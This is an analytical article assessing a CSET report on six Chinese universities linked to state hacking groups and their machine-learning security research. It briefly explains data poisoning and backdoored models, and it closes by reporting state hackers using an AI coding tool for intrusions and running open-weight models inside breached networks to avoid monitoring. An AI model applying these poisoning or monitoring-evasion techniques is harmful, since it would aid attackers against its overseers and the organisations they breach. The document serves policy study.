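# "Academics, AI, and APTs": the CSET report on Chinese universities and state hacking

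## What the report argues

*Academics, AI, and APTs* is a report on six Chinese universities that had worked with state-backed hacking groups, known as advanced persistent threats (APTs), and whose staff were researching artificial intelligence (AI) for cybersecurity. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published it in March 2021. Its author, Dakota Cary, was a research analyst on CSET's CyberAI Project.

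CSET was publishing steadily on AI and hacking at the time. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), published two months before Cary's report, examined a worst case in which machine learning pushes rival states to hack each other more. Cary went on to study the institutions around the universities. *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, 2021), published in July 2021, covered the 11 universities that the Chinese government had certified as World-Class Cybersecurity Schools, and a paper that September covered the Chinese military's efforts to automate the discovery of software flaws.

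The six universities are Hainan University, Southeast University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Xidian University, Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The list comes from *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research*, an article in The Record, a news site owned by the security firm Recorded Future.

### The basic terms

An advanced persistent threat, or APT, is a skilled hacking group, usually state-backed, that gains covert access to a network and keeps it for a long time. Security firms give these groups numbers (APT1, APT40) or names (Deep Panda). A group often gets in through a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit and a defender can patch. The most valuable flaws are those nobody else has found, and finding them can take very specialised knowledge of a program or coding language. This is why CSET,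 in its summary of the report, treats the conversion of research into working tools as "the currency of cyber operations".

Two arms of the Chinese state matter here: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which is the main civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is the armed forces. The MSS conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad and often hires contractors to do it, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. The PLA plans for wartime attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and its units have run their own spying groups.

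Attribution, the reasoning that links a cyber operation to a person, an organisation or a state, can come in stages. In early March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called HAFNIUM had broken into customers' networks through previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Four months later, the United States and its allies jointly stated that the hackers were affiliated with the MSS.

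Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system adapts to patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In Hoffman's example, developers train a neural network to detect malicious software by giving it many files, some harmful and some benign, and it learns which features distinguish them. It may then recognise harmful files that nobody has seen before. The same approach can model normal traffic on a computer network and flag departures from it, which may indicate an intruder.

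### The four premises

From CSET's summary one can reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. The six universities have worked with China's state hacking teams.
2. Military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of opening civilian research to military and security use, shortens the path from academic work to operations.
3. Staff at all six universities are now researching machine learning for cybersecurity.
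4. If that research passes into operations as earlier university work did, then the universities' publications give some indication of what future operations will look like.

CSET does not claim in the summary that hackers have used a machine-learning technique from one of these universities in a real intrusion. It offers a precedent instead. Over the previous decade, the security services had "repeatedly turned to select university faculty" for research on hacking techniques and, in some cases, to run operations. Doing research and running operations are different kinds of help. A professor who runs an operation, or a graduate who joins a hacking team, shows that people move from universities to the security services. Whether hackers also adopt methods published in journals is a separate question, although people who move do take their knowledge with them.

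The link is also much closer at some universities than at others. CSET's short description of the report gives the range as "from recruitment to running cyber operations". Asked about it a year later, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cary (2022) described a spectrum from ordinary teaching to direct help with military operations. He thought most Chinese universities were probably near the teaching end, but said the full distribution was unclear. Where a university and the PLA openly run a laboratory together, he called the pipeline from lab to field "clear and direct", which is a fair description of a joint laboratory but would be a poor one of a university that mainly contributes well-trained graduates.

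The claim is somewhat stronger outside the summary. Cary told The Record, without qualification, that the partnerships "allow state-sponsored hackers to quickly move research from the lab to the field". CSET's short description has the same sentence, followed by the milder claim that the AI research "may translate" into future capabilities. The report should be judged by the summary's conditional version, which is enough for CSET's intended use of helping analysts judge how China might try to apply machine learning. Reading published papers takes little effort, so a modest chance of transfer would justify it, but a sanction or a visa ban would need a much stronger case.

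### How much difference AI would make

In its summary, CSET writes that AI, and machine learning as its dominant form, "almost certainly will not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace". It expects smaller changes, with AI systems becoming targets for hackers and machine learning becoming one more tool for attackers and defenders. An advantage gained this way might be brief, but CSET argues that even a brief one can bring a government lasting gains.

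This is hard to reconcile with the closing paragraph of the same summary, where CSET writes that machine learning could be "a game-changing technology" and that its application to traditional cyber operations "may prove to be transformative". The first quotation is about competition between nations in general, so it need not contradict a caveat about cyberspace, but the second is specifically about hacking. The most charitable reading is that if China and the United States both get faster tools, the daily practice of hacking could change a lot while the balance between them stays roughly the same. CSET does not draw that distinction in the summary, and "almost certainly" is still a strong phrase to use alongside a possible transformation.

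Hoffman, writing for the same centre, was more worried about the strategic effects. Defences built on machine learning have flaws that defenders can't simply patch, because they arise from how the system draws inferences from data. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker may have to break in long before the attack to study the system, or sabotage it during development. The defender does best if it knows the attacker's method in advance, which gives it a reason to break into the attacker's networks. Each side may then mistake the other's spying for preparation to strike. Hoffman calls this forecast speculative and assumes, without arguing for it, that automated defences will work at scale, so the forecast doesn't refute CSET's caveat.

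*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, casts further doubt on the caveat by giving reasons why AI may favour attackers. The strongest models cost a lot to run, and a defender may be unable to afford to use them on everything it has to protect, while an attacker can concentrate them on one weak spot. Future systems might also carry out whole attacks at machine speed. If these reasons hold, CSET's sentence from 2021 was too confident, and the universities' research would matter more than it has to for Cary's argument to work.

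### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is a state strategy for joining China's civilian and defence economies, so that the two share resources and advances in one benefit the other. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, lists data, capital, personnel, equipment and technology among the things to be shared. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a national priority, and since 2017 a central commission under his direction has overseen it. The strategy's instruments include joint laboratories, investment funds, prize competitions and a website where the PLA advertises what it wants to buy. China's five-year plan for 2021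 to 2025 names cyberspace and AI among the fields the strategy covers.

An arrangement counts as fusion when it gives a military or security body special influence over, or access to, a university's work or people. The body might set the research problem, share the laboratory or get an early look at the best students. State funding alone is not fusion, since governments all over the world pay for laboratories and computer science degrees. Cary cites a clear case of fusion from 2017, when the Strategic Support Force, which then included the PLA's hackers, signed an agreement with nine institutions. The universities among them, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Harbin Institute of Technology, were to recommend talented people to the force for priority recruitment.

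Even this test does not clearly separate China from the United States, whose defence research agency, DARPA, has worked with universities for decades. Chinese scholars use the same term for the American system. Cary testified that the US government "does not work with universities to conduct offensive research for cyber operations", whereas China's security services do. He cites no source for this. In the same testimony he describes a 2016 DARPA contest, which China then imitated, that rewarded tools for automatically finding, patching and exploiting flaws. He considers these tools useful for offence as well as defence. The contrast may well hold for direct collaboration on operations, but it is a matter of degree for research that could serve either purpose.

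Cary also uses the term "fusion" a little more broadly than Kania, whose definition concerns the armed forces and the defence economy. Several of the partnerships in the report are with the MSS, a civilian service. CSET includes them by defining fusion as bringing private resources and developments into "state use". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also counts the MSS's use of contractors as part of fusion. The report's argument does not depend on the broader definition, but under the narrower one, evidence about how well the PLA buys technology from civilians is only indirect evidence about what the MSS gets from a university.

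### Whether the policy works

In his second premise, Cary assumes that fusion does at least some of what Beijing wants from it. In January 2021, two months before his report came out, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, a visiting researcher at CSET, had warned against that assumption in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*. They called fusion "primarily aspirational" and read the leadership's constant talk of it as a sign of worry about slow progress. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech firms did any defence work, up from under 1 percent in 2010. Large state-owned companies still dominated the arms business, and a licence to enter it could cost a private firm about $141,000 and take years to obtain.

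Kania and Laskai also rejected the common claim that Chinese law obliges companies to hand technology to the military. No statute said so, and companies sometimes stalled when officials made demands. The ride-hailing firm Didi, for example, once answered a regulator's request for user data with paper printouts. The two were concerned about the practical effects of such misreadings. A US proclamation of May 2020 had barred certain Chinese students and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion, and had defined the strategy as the acquisition and diversion of foreign technology, a definition only loosely related to the policy's purpose.

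This is a serious objection to sweeping statements about China, but a weaker one to claims about six named universities. Kania and Laskai's figures for low participation are about companies, and they also report that several hundred universities receive military funding, teach military students or conduct defence research. The obstacles they describe are also specific to weapons procurement, where a product may have thousands of suppliers. Hacking needs far less. Cary told the commission that most operators require a computer, an internet connection and training. A technique can therefore reach them through a research project or a new recruit without any weapons licence.

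Cybersecurity has since become something of an exception on legal compulsion. According to Cary, China began in late 2021 to require companies and individuals doing business there to report software vulnerabilities to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission regards the rule as a steady source of flaws for state hackers. The rule took effect after Cary's report, so it cannot support what he wrote in March, but it does compel researchers in the field he was writing about to report what they find to the state.

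Later procurement data partly support his case. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and universities with old military ties were still the leading contractors, much as Kania and Laskai would have expected. But civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong. The notices cover goods as varied as drones and translation software, so they are much better evidence that the PLA buys AI from universities than that it gets hacking tools from them. McFaul and colleagues also could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the pattern.

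The cause may not matter much for Cary's purposes. Kania still doubted in 2023 that China would achieve truly seamless integration, but called the policy "a critical enabler" of the country's military rise, and a few partnerships can work even if the national programme mostly disappoints. Some of the partnerships also predate the current push. Computers and email addresses at Shanghai Jiao Tong turned up in PLA hacking campaigns between 2010 and 2014, years before Xi's commission first met.

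## What counts as a tie to a hacking group

A university can have a tie to a hacking group in at least four ways. Its graduates may join the group. The university may teach or do research jointly with the security service that runs the group. A member of staff may take part in operations, with or without the university's knowledge. Or the university may support operations as an institution, such as by lending its premises or equipment. Only institutional support makes the university a participant in hacking, whereas a graduate's choice of employer may have very little to do with the university.

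The spectrum in Cary's testimony is a rough guide to where the six universities stand, although Hainan probably belongs closer to the operational end than he placed it.

| University | Linked group | Cary's placement | Closest tie claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | APT1 | Education | Recruitment of graduates |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | APT1 | Education | Recruitment of graduates |
| Xidian | APT3 | Middle | Joint degree with the MSS bureau that managed the group |
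| Hainan | APT40 | Middle | Professor involved in the group's operations |
| Southeast | Deep Panda | Middle | Professor's hacking contest linked to a real attack |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | APT1 | Operations | Staff and university accounts linked to hacking |

### Zhejiang and Harbin

Zhejiang and Harbin are both on the list because a 2013 report by the security firm Mandiant named them as places where APT1, also known as Unit 61398 of the PLA, recruited. Nobody has directly tied Zhejiang to a particular hacking campaign, according to The Record, and Harbin was not directly involved in any attacks either.

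Cary adds that old web pages list many graduates of Harbin's cybersecurity school from 2008 to 2014 as having joined the PLA's 54th Research Institute, an electronic warfare body. US prosecutors charged four members of that institute in 2020 with hacking the credit bureau Equifax. The Record describes the recruits as former Harbin employees, which would be a closer tie, but Cary's version is safer because he did the research. Neither account says that any of the four defendants came from Harbin, so the Equifax case is evidence about the kind of employer these graduates chose rather than about the university's own actions.

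Harbin does have deep, more general ties to the military. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* rates it "very high" risk and lists it as holding top-secret credentials. It is also one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a set of universities close to the arms industry. Its 2017 agreement with the Strategic Support Force makes it more than a passive recruiting ground. But that force ran space missions as well as hacking, and the full agreement is not public, so the agreement may not involve hacking.

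All of this fits poorly with the headline claim in CSET's *Academics, AI, and APTs* that the six universities "previously worked with" state hacking teams. A unit can hire a university's graduates without the university doing anything. The Record reports that the CSET team regards repeated recruitment from a university's staff or students as an informal partnership, but Cary told the commission that China's ways of finding and recruiting talent are "typical for governments". Zhejiang also teaches students to write intelligence reports, so it may well be deliberately preparing some of them for such jobs, but that still isn't working with a hacking team. "Worked with" fits four of the universities at most, so the looser phrase CSET uses elsewhere, "have relationships with", is easier to defend for all six.

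### Xidian

Xidian runs a joint graduate degree with the Guangdong bureau of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, an MSS body. Xidian handles admissions and awards the degrees. The bureau provides practical training and assigns students MSS employees as mentors. Students then work with bureau staff on research projects that meet the bureau's "actual needs", a Chinese phrase that Cary quotes. The partnership began in 2017, according to The Record.

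The connection to APT3 is through the bureau, which managed the contractor behind the hacking group. In May 2017, an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth identified that contractor as Boyusec, a Guangzhou company. Recorded Future then corroborated that Boyusec worked for the MSS, and described APT3 as the first hacking group attributed directly to the MSS with high confidence.

Each of these links is reasonably well supported, but together they don't establish a tie between Xidian and APT3. The degree began the same year researchers exposed the group, and Cary does not place any Xidian student or professor on the APT3 team. He describes a university working with the managers of a hacking team. That may be more useful for predicting future operations, because the programme is a standing arrangement in which students solve technical problems for an intelligence service, and it could outlast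 any one contractor.

Xidian also had an earlier relationship with the PLA's Third Department, which was responsible for cyberespionage until the military reorganised in 2015. Cary gives no details of the relationship.

### Hainan

Cary told the commission that the U.S. Justice Department had indicted an MSS officer and a Hainan University professor in 2020, but the department's *Indictment* (2021) in the APT40 case differs from this account in its date and defendants. A grand jury in San Diego returned it on 28 May 2021, and it became public that July. It charges three officers of the MSS's Hainan department (Ding Xiaoyang, Cheng Qingmin and Zhu Yunmin) and one hacker, Wu Shurong. The professor appears in it as "Professor G.J.", a computer scientist at an unnamed university in Hainan, but is not a defendant.

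The allegations about G.J. are still serious. Prosecutors say that the MSS's Hainan department set up a front company, Hainan Xiandun, in 2011 and gave the university library as its address. G.J. allegedly helped to manage the company's payroll, staff benefits and recruitment. On 21 February 2014, according to the indictment, Ding confirmed with G.J. from the department's headquarters that payroll and social benefits had been paid. The conspirators also allegedly worked with the university to find recruits through hacking contests with cash prizes in 2013 and 2016. They allegedly hired linguists from its School of Foreign Languages to interpret stolen material, including research on Ebola and submersible vehicles. The victims were in a dozen countries.

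Running a hacking company's payroll is operational support, which is the main reason to move Hainan further along Cary's spectrum. He grouped it with universities that "mix education, hands-on practice, and career placement", which understates the allegation. But he overstated the professor's role by calling the front company one of the professor's own. Prosecutors say the MSS created it and the professor helped run it.

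It is harder to tell how much the university knew. Prosecutors write of "staff and professors", in the plural, but also say the conspirators coordinated with the university "surreptitiously" on the contests. That could mean they hid the arrangement from outsiders, or hid the real sponsor from most of the university. The library address is also ambiguous, since a company can put an address on a form without occupying the building.

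The university's name comes from Intrusion Truth. In January 2020 posts quoted by the security writer Paganini, the group identified Gu Jian, a professor of information security and former PLA member, as the contact person for an APT front company. It also wrote that Hainan Xiandun appeared to operate from the Hainan University library. The initials and the library match the indictment. The Record wrote that these posts had already exposed much of what prosecutors announced in 2021, and Cary's mistaken date may come from them.

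CSET's report came out two months before the grand jury acted, so the case against the professor then rested largely on an anonymous blog and was weaker than it is now. Outsiders cannot check the bloggers' motives or sources. However, as Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers* describes, the bloggers do set out the steps of their investigations, which often start from mistakes such as a hacker using one email address for both attack servers and family photographs. Their identifications of APT3's contractor and APT40's front company have both held up, but if a government were feeding the group information, that government's later agreement would not be independent confirmation.

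An indictment is not proof either. The U.S. Department of Justice notes in *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* that the details are allegations. A court may never test them, since the defendants live in China. But one allegation describes a conversation about payroll on a given day, which suggests that investigators had more evidence than public web pages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) and partner agencies have since repeated the assessment that APT40 works for the MSS, which supports the attribution of the group but adds no evidence about the professor.

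The indictment also describes a "Professor L.J." at a second institution, a college of technology in Hainan, who allegedly helped recruit hackers. That college is not among Cary's six, so his list may not be complete.

### Shanghai Jiao Tong

The evidence on Shanghai Jiao Tong is older and comes mostly from the press. Cary traces it to leaks published by the New York Times and later reporting by Reuters. The Record summarises four pieces of evidence: news reports linked university employees to APT1's hacks, staff published research with members of the group, hackers registered attack infrastructure with university email addresses, and the School of Information Security Engineering shared a site with a military base.

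Email addresses and computers are the weakest of these, because hackers routinely use other people's. According to the APT40 indictment, the group took over the email account of a laboratory director at a university in Hawaii and used it to send malicious messages to laboratories at four other American universities. That isn't evidence that the university in Hawaii was working with the MSS. An address at Shanghai Jiao Tong might likewise have belonged to a former student or a victim.

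Joint papers and a shared site are much harder to dismiss, because they require willing people on both sides. They make a working relationship between the university and Unit 61398 quite likely. But they are evidence only of research and proximity, so the case for operational help still depends on the press reports and the technical traces.

Cary concedes that those traces have apparently faded, but testified that the university "almost certainly still supports operations". As evidence, he then describes a research programme whose stated work includes "APT attack testing and defense", which he reads as "a bold admission of their own APT work". But a laboratory that tested defences against APTs would describe itself in much the same way, and the phrase comes from a list that also includes security testing for connected networks. Continued support is plausible given the university's military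 ties, but "almost certainly" is too strong for this evidence.

### Southeast and the Anthem breach

In February 2015 the American health insurer Anthem disclosed that hackers had broken into its network. They had exposed about 78.8 million records. Investigators suspected a Chinese state group that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Deep Panda. The link to Southeast University comes from ThreatConnect's *The Anthem Hack*, a post by a security firm in Virginia, and has several steps:

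1. ThreatConnect had found malware in 2014 that contacted a web domain imitating Wellpoint, Anthem's former name, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. The malware carried a digital signature from a Korean company, DTOPTOOLZ.
2. Malware of the same type, with the same signature, was aimed at VAE, a US defence contractor, in May 2014.
3. The VAE malware contained a fixed server address. The only suspicious domain that ThreatConnect found at that address was the website of a hacking contest, the TOPSEC Cup.
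4. A joint research centre of Southeast University and a security company, Beijing Topsec, sponsored the contest. Its announcements gave Song Yubo, a Southeast professor, as the contact.

The Derusbi malware alone would not identify Deep Panda, because several Chinese groups use it and US prosecutors list it among APT40's tools. The signature narrows the possibilities, although it also appears on the Korean company's own advertising software. The shared server is the strongest link between the contest and the attempt on VAE. The announcements make Song's role in the contest clear, but the email address used to register the website differed from his by an underscore, and ThreatConnect called that match a "soft link".

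ThreatConnect's post is partly an advertisement for its threat-intelligence platform, but the company published the file fingerprints and server addresses so that other analysts could check them. That makes its claims easier to verify than an anonymous leak to a newspaper.

Registration for the contest ran from 4 to 14 May 2014, so The Record has the year right. Cary mistakenly told the commission that the contest took place in 2015.

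He also testified that Song offered students points for trying to get into the network of a US defence contractor. ThreatConnect's evidence does not establish this. Entrants in the preliminary round had to gain remote access to a network, but ThreatConnect found the announcement's details "extremely ambiguous". Rich Barger of ThreatConnect told Nakashima (2015), in *Security firm finds link between China and Anthem hack*, only that the attempt to break into VAE's network was possibly part of the contest. VAE told Krebs on Security (2015) that it knew of no successful break-in.

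Cary's alternative is that the professor was helping with an operation from university equipment, alongside Beijing Topsec. This seems somewhat more likely than the student contest explanation. Giving its signed malware to students in a contest with open registration would be a strange risk for a state group, and ThreatConnect thought the server overlap was probably the attackers' mistake. But the server address was registered to what looks like a web-hosting business in Shenzhen, so it doesn't show that the operation used university equipment.

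A third possibility, which Cary does not raise, is that Beijing Topsec, or someone working for it, used one server for two jobs, while Song only organised a contest. The company's founder had said that about half of its start-up capital came from the PLA. James Mulvenon, an analyst who worked with ThreatConnect, described the company to Nakashima as a contractor of choice for both the PLA and the MSS. Krebs on Security said the whole pattern could be a coincidence, but thought that unlikely given the number of connections.

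Southeast's other ties do not depend on any of this. A 2012 study for the commission by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman had already named Song and his research centre as recipients of state grants. According to ThreatConnect, Southeast was one of only three Chinese academic institutions with money from all five grant programmes in question, and Song had done research under an MSS programme. The university also runs Purple Mountain Laboratory jointly with the Strategic Support Force. Cary thinks this lasting research relationship matters more than the contest, and he is probably right.

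### How the Anthem claim hardened

Barger told Nakashima that the links pointed to entities sponsored by the Chinese government but did not reveal who had carried out the Anthem hack. He had earlier speculated to Krebs on Security that "it could be that this was all just a class project". *Looking Back to Look Forward*, a retrospective by the security company DomainTools, later suggested that a Southeast professor "may ultimately have masterminded the attack". By 2021 The Record was reporting without qualification that the contest gave points for hacking real American targets.

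The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the strongest claims. In a footnote to its 2022 report, it wrote that "Southeast University allegedly hacked the healthcare insurance company Anthem in 2015", and that Shanghai Jiao Tong allegedly hacked Google and other companies in 2009. Its sources were ASPI's tracker and, for Google, a 2010 New York Times article. The Anthem claim is inaccurate even with the word "allegedly", because ThreatConnect had not accused the university of that hack. ThreatConnect's evidence concerned a professor, a company and a server involved in a failed attack on a different target.

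Broad categories make this kind of slippage easy. *The China defence universities tracker*, the report on ASPI's database, counts at least 15 civilian universities as implicated in "cyberattacks, illegal exports or espionage". A university might be counted because of one employee's conduct or because of an institutional programme, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which.

Later findings on Anthem support state involvement more than they clarify Southeast's part. An investigation led by seven state insurance commissioners concluded that a foreign government had probably recruited the hacker (Fortune, 2017). Healthcare Innovation's *More Links Found Between China and Anthem Hack* reports that China denied any involvement. The denial is weak evidence either way, because a government would deny such an operation whether or not it was responsible. It also does not explain why a contest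 website and a piece of malware shared a server.

The commission's wording matters because the same chapter recommends financial bans on universities affiliated with APT groups. It could have kept to ThreatConnect's findings that a contest sponsored by a Southeast research centre shared a server with an attempted attack on a defence contractor, and that the malware in that attempt matched malware from the Anthem case.

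## What the AI research shows, and whether it reaches operations

CSET found research on using AI for cybersecurity at all six universities, but research programmes on attacking and defending AI systems themselves at only two.

### The main techniques

Most of the published work concerns detection. Anomaly detectors flag departures from a network's normal traffic, so in theory they can catch an attack nobody has seen before. But normal activity varies so much that false alarms are a chronic problem. When millions of people began working from home in 2020, many companies found that the patterns their detectors had learned no longer applied (Musser and Garriott, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2021).

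Early antivirus products looked for exact sequences of bytes from known malware, a method that fails when malware rewrites itself each time it spreads. A machine-learning classifier can often pick out the features that these variants still share.

Researchers often look for vulnerabilities with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of altered, partly random inputs to see which make it crash. A crash may indicate a vulnerability. Machine learning can use past successes to predict which inputs are worth trying. NeuFuzz, one fuzzer that uses machine learning, found three times as many crash-causing inputs as a modified version of a leading conventional fuzzer.

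Attacks on AI systems often begin during training. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, for instance by labelling harmful files as safe. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants.

### What the universities published

The Record describes the research at each university:

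| University | AI research on security |
|---|---|
| Hainan | A paper on early warning of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic |
| Southeast | Defensive work, including anomaly detection |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Mostly detection of malicious links, hijacked computers and intrusions; some work on finding software flaws, guessing passwords and spotting users of the Tor anonymity network |
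| Xidian | Finding, exploiting and patching software flaws; detecting malware; beating other machine-learning systems |
| Zhejiang | Attacking and defending AI systems, including data poisoning and backdoors |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Two papers, on classifying software bugs and analysing how software behaves |

CSET acknowledges in its summary that most of the papers were defensive, and writes that "at least one known state-backed hacker" was working on anomaly detection. This is presumably Song Yubo, the Southeast professor behind the 2014 hacking contest, since The Record describes the contest's organiser as researching the same subject. If so, "known" overstates the evidence against him.

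CSET draws a broader conclusion from an article by the director of a research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong, who analyzed trends in machine learning and cybersecurity for an MSS periodical. CSET concluded that such research "is moving from academic journals to strategy forums". The article shows that the MSS wanted to hear from him, but it is a survey of trends, not a hacking technique. The bureau that published it also handles the cybersecurity of government agencies, so its readers may have had defensive reasons to be interested.

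Zhejiang's courses are ambiguous evidence too. Private firms such as Recorded Future and ThreatConnect sell intelligence on hackers, so its training in intelligence writing could be useful outside national security, though CSET's team thought it would be of little use there. American universities can also seek government certification in cyber operations, as Cary describes in his paper on China's talent pipeline. Zhejiang's classes on attacking and defending AI systems are even weaker evidence, because AI teaching is common at such schools. According to CSET, China's 11 certified cybersecurity schools offer more AI classes than 20 American universities certified in cyber operations.

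### When defensive research is evidence of offence

Musser and Garriott regard most uses of machine learning in security as dual-use, meaning that they can help both attackers and defenders, though not always equally. Attackers have little need to detect their own attacks. They might study a detector to learn how to evade it, but a university that set out to help hackers would be unlikely to start by building one.

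A paper is evidence of offensive intent only if researchers who help hackers are more likely to write it than researchers who don't. This is barely true of papers on anomaly detection, since researchers proposed neural networks for it in the early 1990s and DARPA was promoting work on intrusion detection by 1999. Better evidence would be a sponsor in an intelligence service, or a project that built working attacks instead of only finding flaws.

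MERICS (2023), a German think tank that studies China, compiled examples of foreign researchers writing AI papers with Chinese cybersecurity schools and APT-linked institutions. Its search terms included both "automated anomaly detection" and "automated exploit". Searching this broadly is reasonable for a first pass, but the resulting list can group researchers who helped detect intruders with those who helped automate attacks.

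Research on vulnerability discovery is hard to classify as defensive or offensive because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find software flaws and another tool, CodeMender, to fix them. A hacking group with an agent like Big Sleep could exploit the flaws it finds instead of fixing them.

At Xidian, two professors who claimed an affiliation with the security services worked on finding, exploiting and patching software flaws. They concluded that AI was best suited to finding them, and one submitted 20 flaws to China's National Vulnerability Database. Submitting flaws is weaker evidence of defensive intent in China than in most countries, where it usually helps to get them fixed. According to Recorded Future, whose findings Cary cites, the MSS had delayed publishing flaws submitted to China's public database and used some of the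 most severe in hacking operations. A Chinese researcher with purely defensive aims could therefore unknowingly supply an attack if the MSS sees the flaw before it is patched.

### The missing papers at Harbin

Of 51 papers on AI at the Harbin Institute of Technology, 49 were about medicine. CSET suggested that Harbin's clearance for top-secret projects could explain the lack of security papers, because it would prevent the university from publishing that work. This is CSET's boldest inference, since it rests on papers that CSET did not find.

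A short calculation shows how little the gap can prove alone. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that Harbin does secret research on AI and cybersecurity. If it does, the analyst expects few public papers with probability 0.9. If it does not, few papers are still likely, with probability 0.7, because the staff may simply be interested in other things. By Bayes' rule, the probability of secret work given few papers is:

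(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The missing papers have raised the analyst's estimate of the probability of secret work by six percentage points. With the same figures, a large number of papers would have lowered it to 25%. An analyst can't treat both a long publication list and a short one as signs of secret work.

Even 0.9 may be too high. Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, counted 45,940 AI papers by PLA-affiliated authors in China's main academic database between 2010 and 2019. Organisations with many secrets can still publish a great deal. Murdick and colleagues think the security forces mostly avoid discussing specific applications in public, though, which could explain a gap in one sensitive subject. They also found only 21 papers by MSS-affiliated authors over more than 15 years. There is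 so much other evidence of the MSS's technical work that few people would conclude from this that it does almost no research.

CSET's researchers also cite government reports about Harbin and the university's own descriptions of its laboratories, and the cybersecurity school advertises nine government-funded research projects. If the analyst thinks such signs are three times as likely with secret work as without it (another invented figure), the probability of secret work rises from 56% to about 79%. That would be a reasonable basis for suspicion, but most of it comes from the reports and laboratory descriptions, and it wouldn't show whether the secret work is offensive.

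Hainan's list is short because its cybersecurity school and related institutes had put their websites behind passwords, which kept CSET from identifying any other work there.

### Other routes to the same capability

If a Chinese hacking group acquires a new automated tool, a professor's paper is only one of the places it might have come from.

China's Robot Hacking Games, which Cary describes in *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), are a more direct route from research to operations. They imitate DARPA's 2016 contest for automated hacking tools. An MSS bureau helped supervise the first contest, in 2017, and a PLA university won it. Military bodies began managing contests in 2019, which lets them see which tools work and recruit the people who built them. Prizes were only about $50,000, but Cary thinks political pressure keeps universities and companies entering.

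The contests were not a route for machine learning into operations, at least in their early years. Cary writes in an endnote that none of the systems in the Chinese games or the DARPA contest used it. Musser and Garriott differ slightly on the DARPA contest, writing that several teams tried machine learning and that the winner used it to generate decoy traffic, but not to find flaws. On either account, the systems still relied mainly on older methods.

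Cary's clearest example of a tool reaching operations also comes from a hacking contest. He cites a 2021 *MIT Technology Review* investigation, which reported that the Chinese government had used a prize-winning iPhone hack against Uyghurs. The case shows that the state can quickly put outside research to use, but that research did not come from an academic journal.

China's 48-hour rule on reporting software flaws applies much more broadly than any university partnership. In 2021 an Alibaba employee reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its American maintainer, Apache, apparently without telling the Chinese government first. Alibaba seems to have lost a government contract as a result, and Cary expects other researchers to be more careful.

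He also obtained figures from a large American platform that pays people for reporting flaws. In 2021 researchers in China earned $4.2 million there, about 10 percent of the total and more than researchers in any other country except the United States. Under the rule, the Chinese government can get the same discoveries for free, and the twenty flaws from one Xidian professor are a small contribution by comparison.

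Contractors are another source. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network built by a group working for a Nanjing company, whose clients included the MSS and the PLA. Lee notes in *Dark models* (2026) that the group had been operating since 2018 and that human engineers had built its scanner years before anyone considered using an AI agent for such work.

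Universities also have routes of their own for passing on research, apart from the laboratories they run with the PLA. Zhejiang University and its provincial government operate Zhejiang Labs, which researches AI for cybersecurity, and a PLA university has a seat on an oversight board. The lab is a plausible channel for the kind of transfer Cary's report anticipates, but he gives no example of a tool that has passed through it.

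### AI in Chinese operations in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the best-documented route into operations has been through general-purpose AI models. In November 2025, the American company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers other malicious uses of its models, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

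Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports, shows how quickly attackers' use of AI spread. In February it reported that attackers in general were becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. By May it described "industrial-scale" use.

In September Google reported that suspected members of UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, had installed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, inside cloud systems they had breached. They could use the victims' computing power and avoid some of the monitoring on commercial AI services. Universities appear in this case only as targets. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) says the group has targeted North American academic research and proprietary work on AI.

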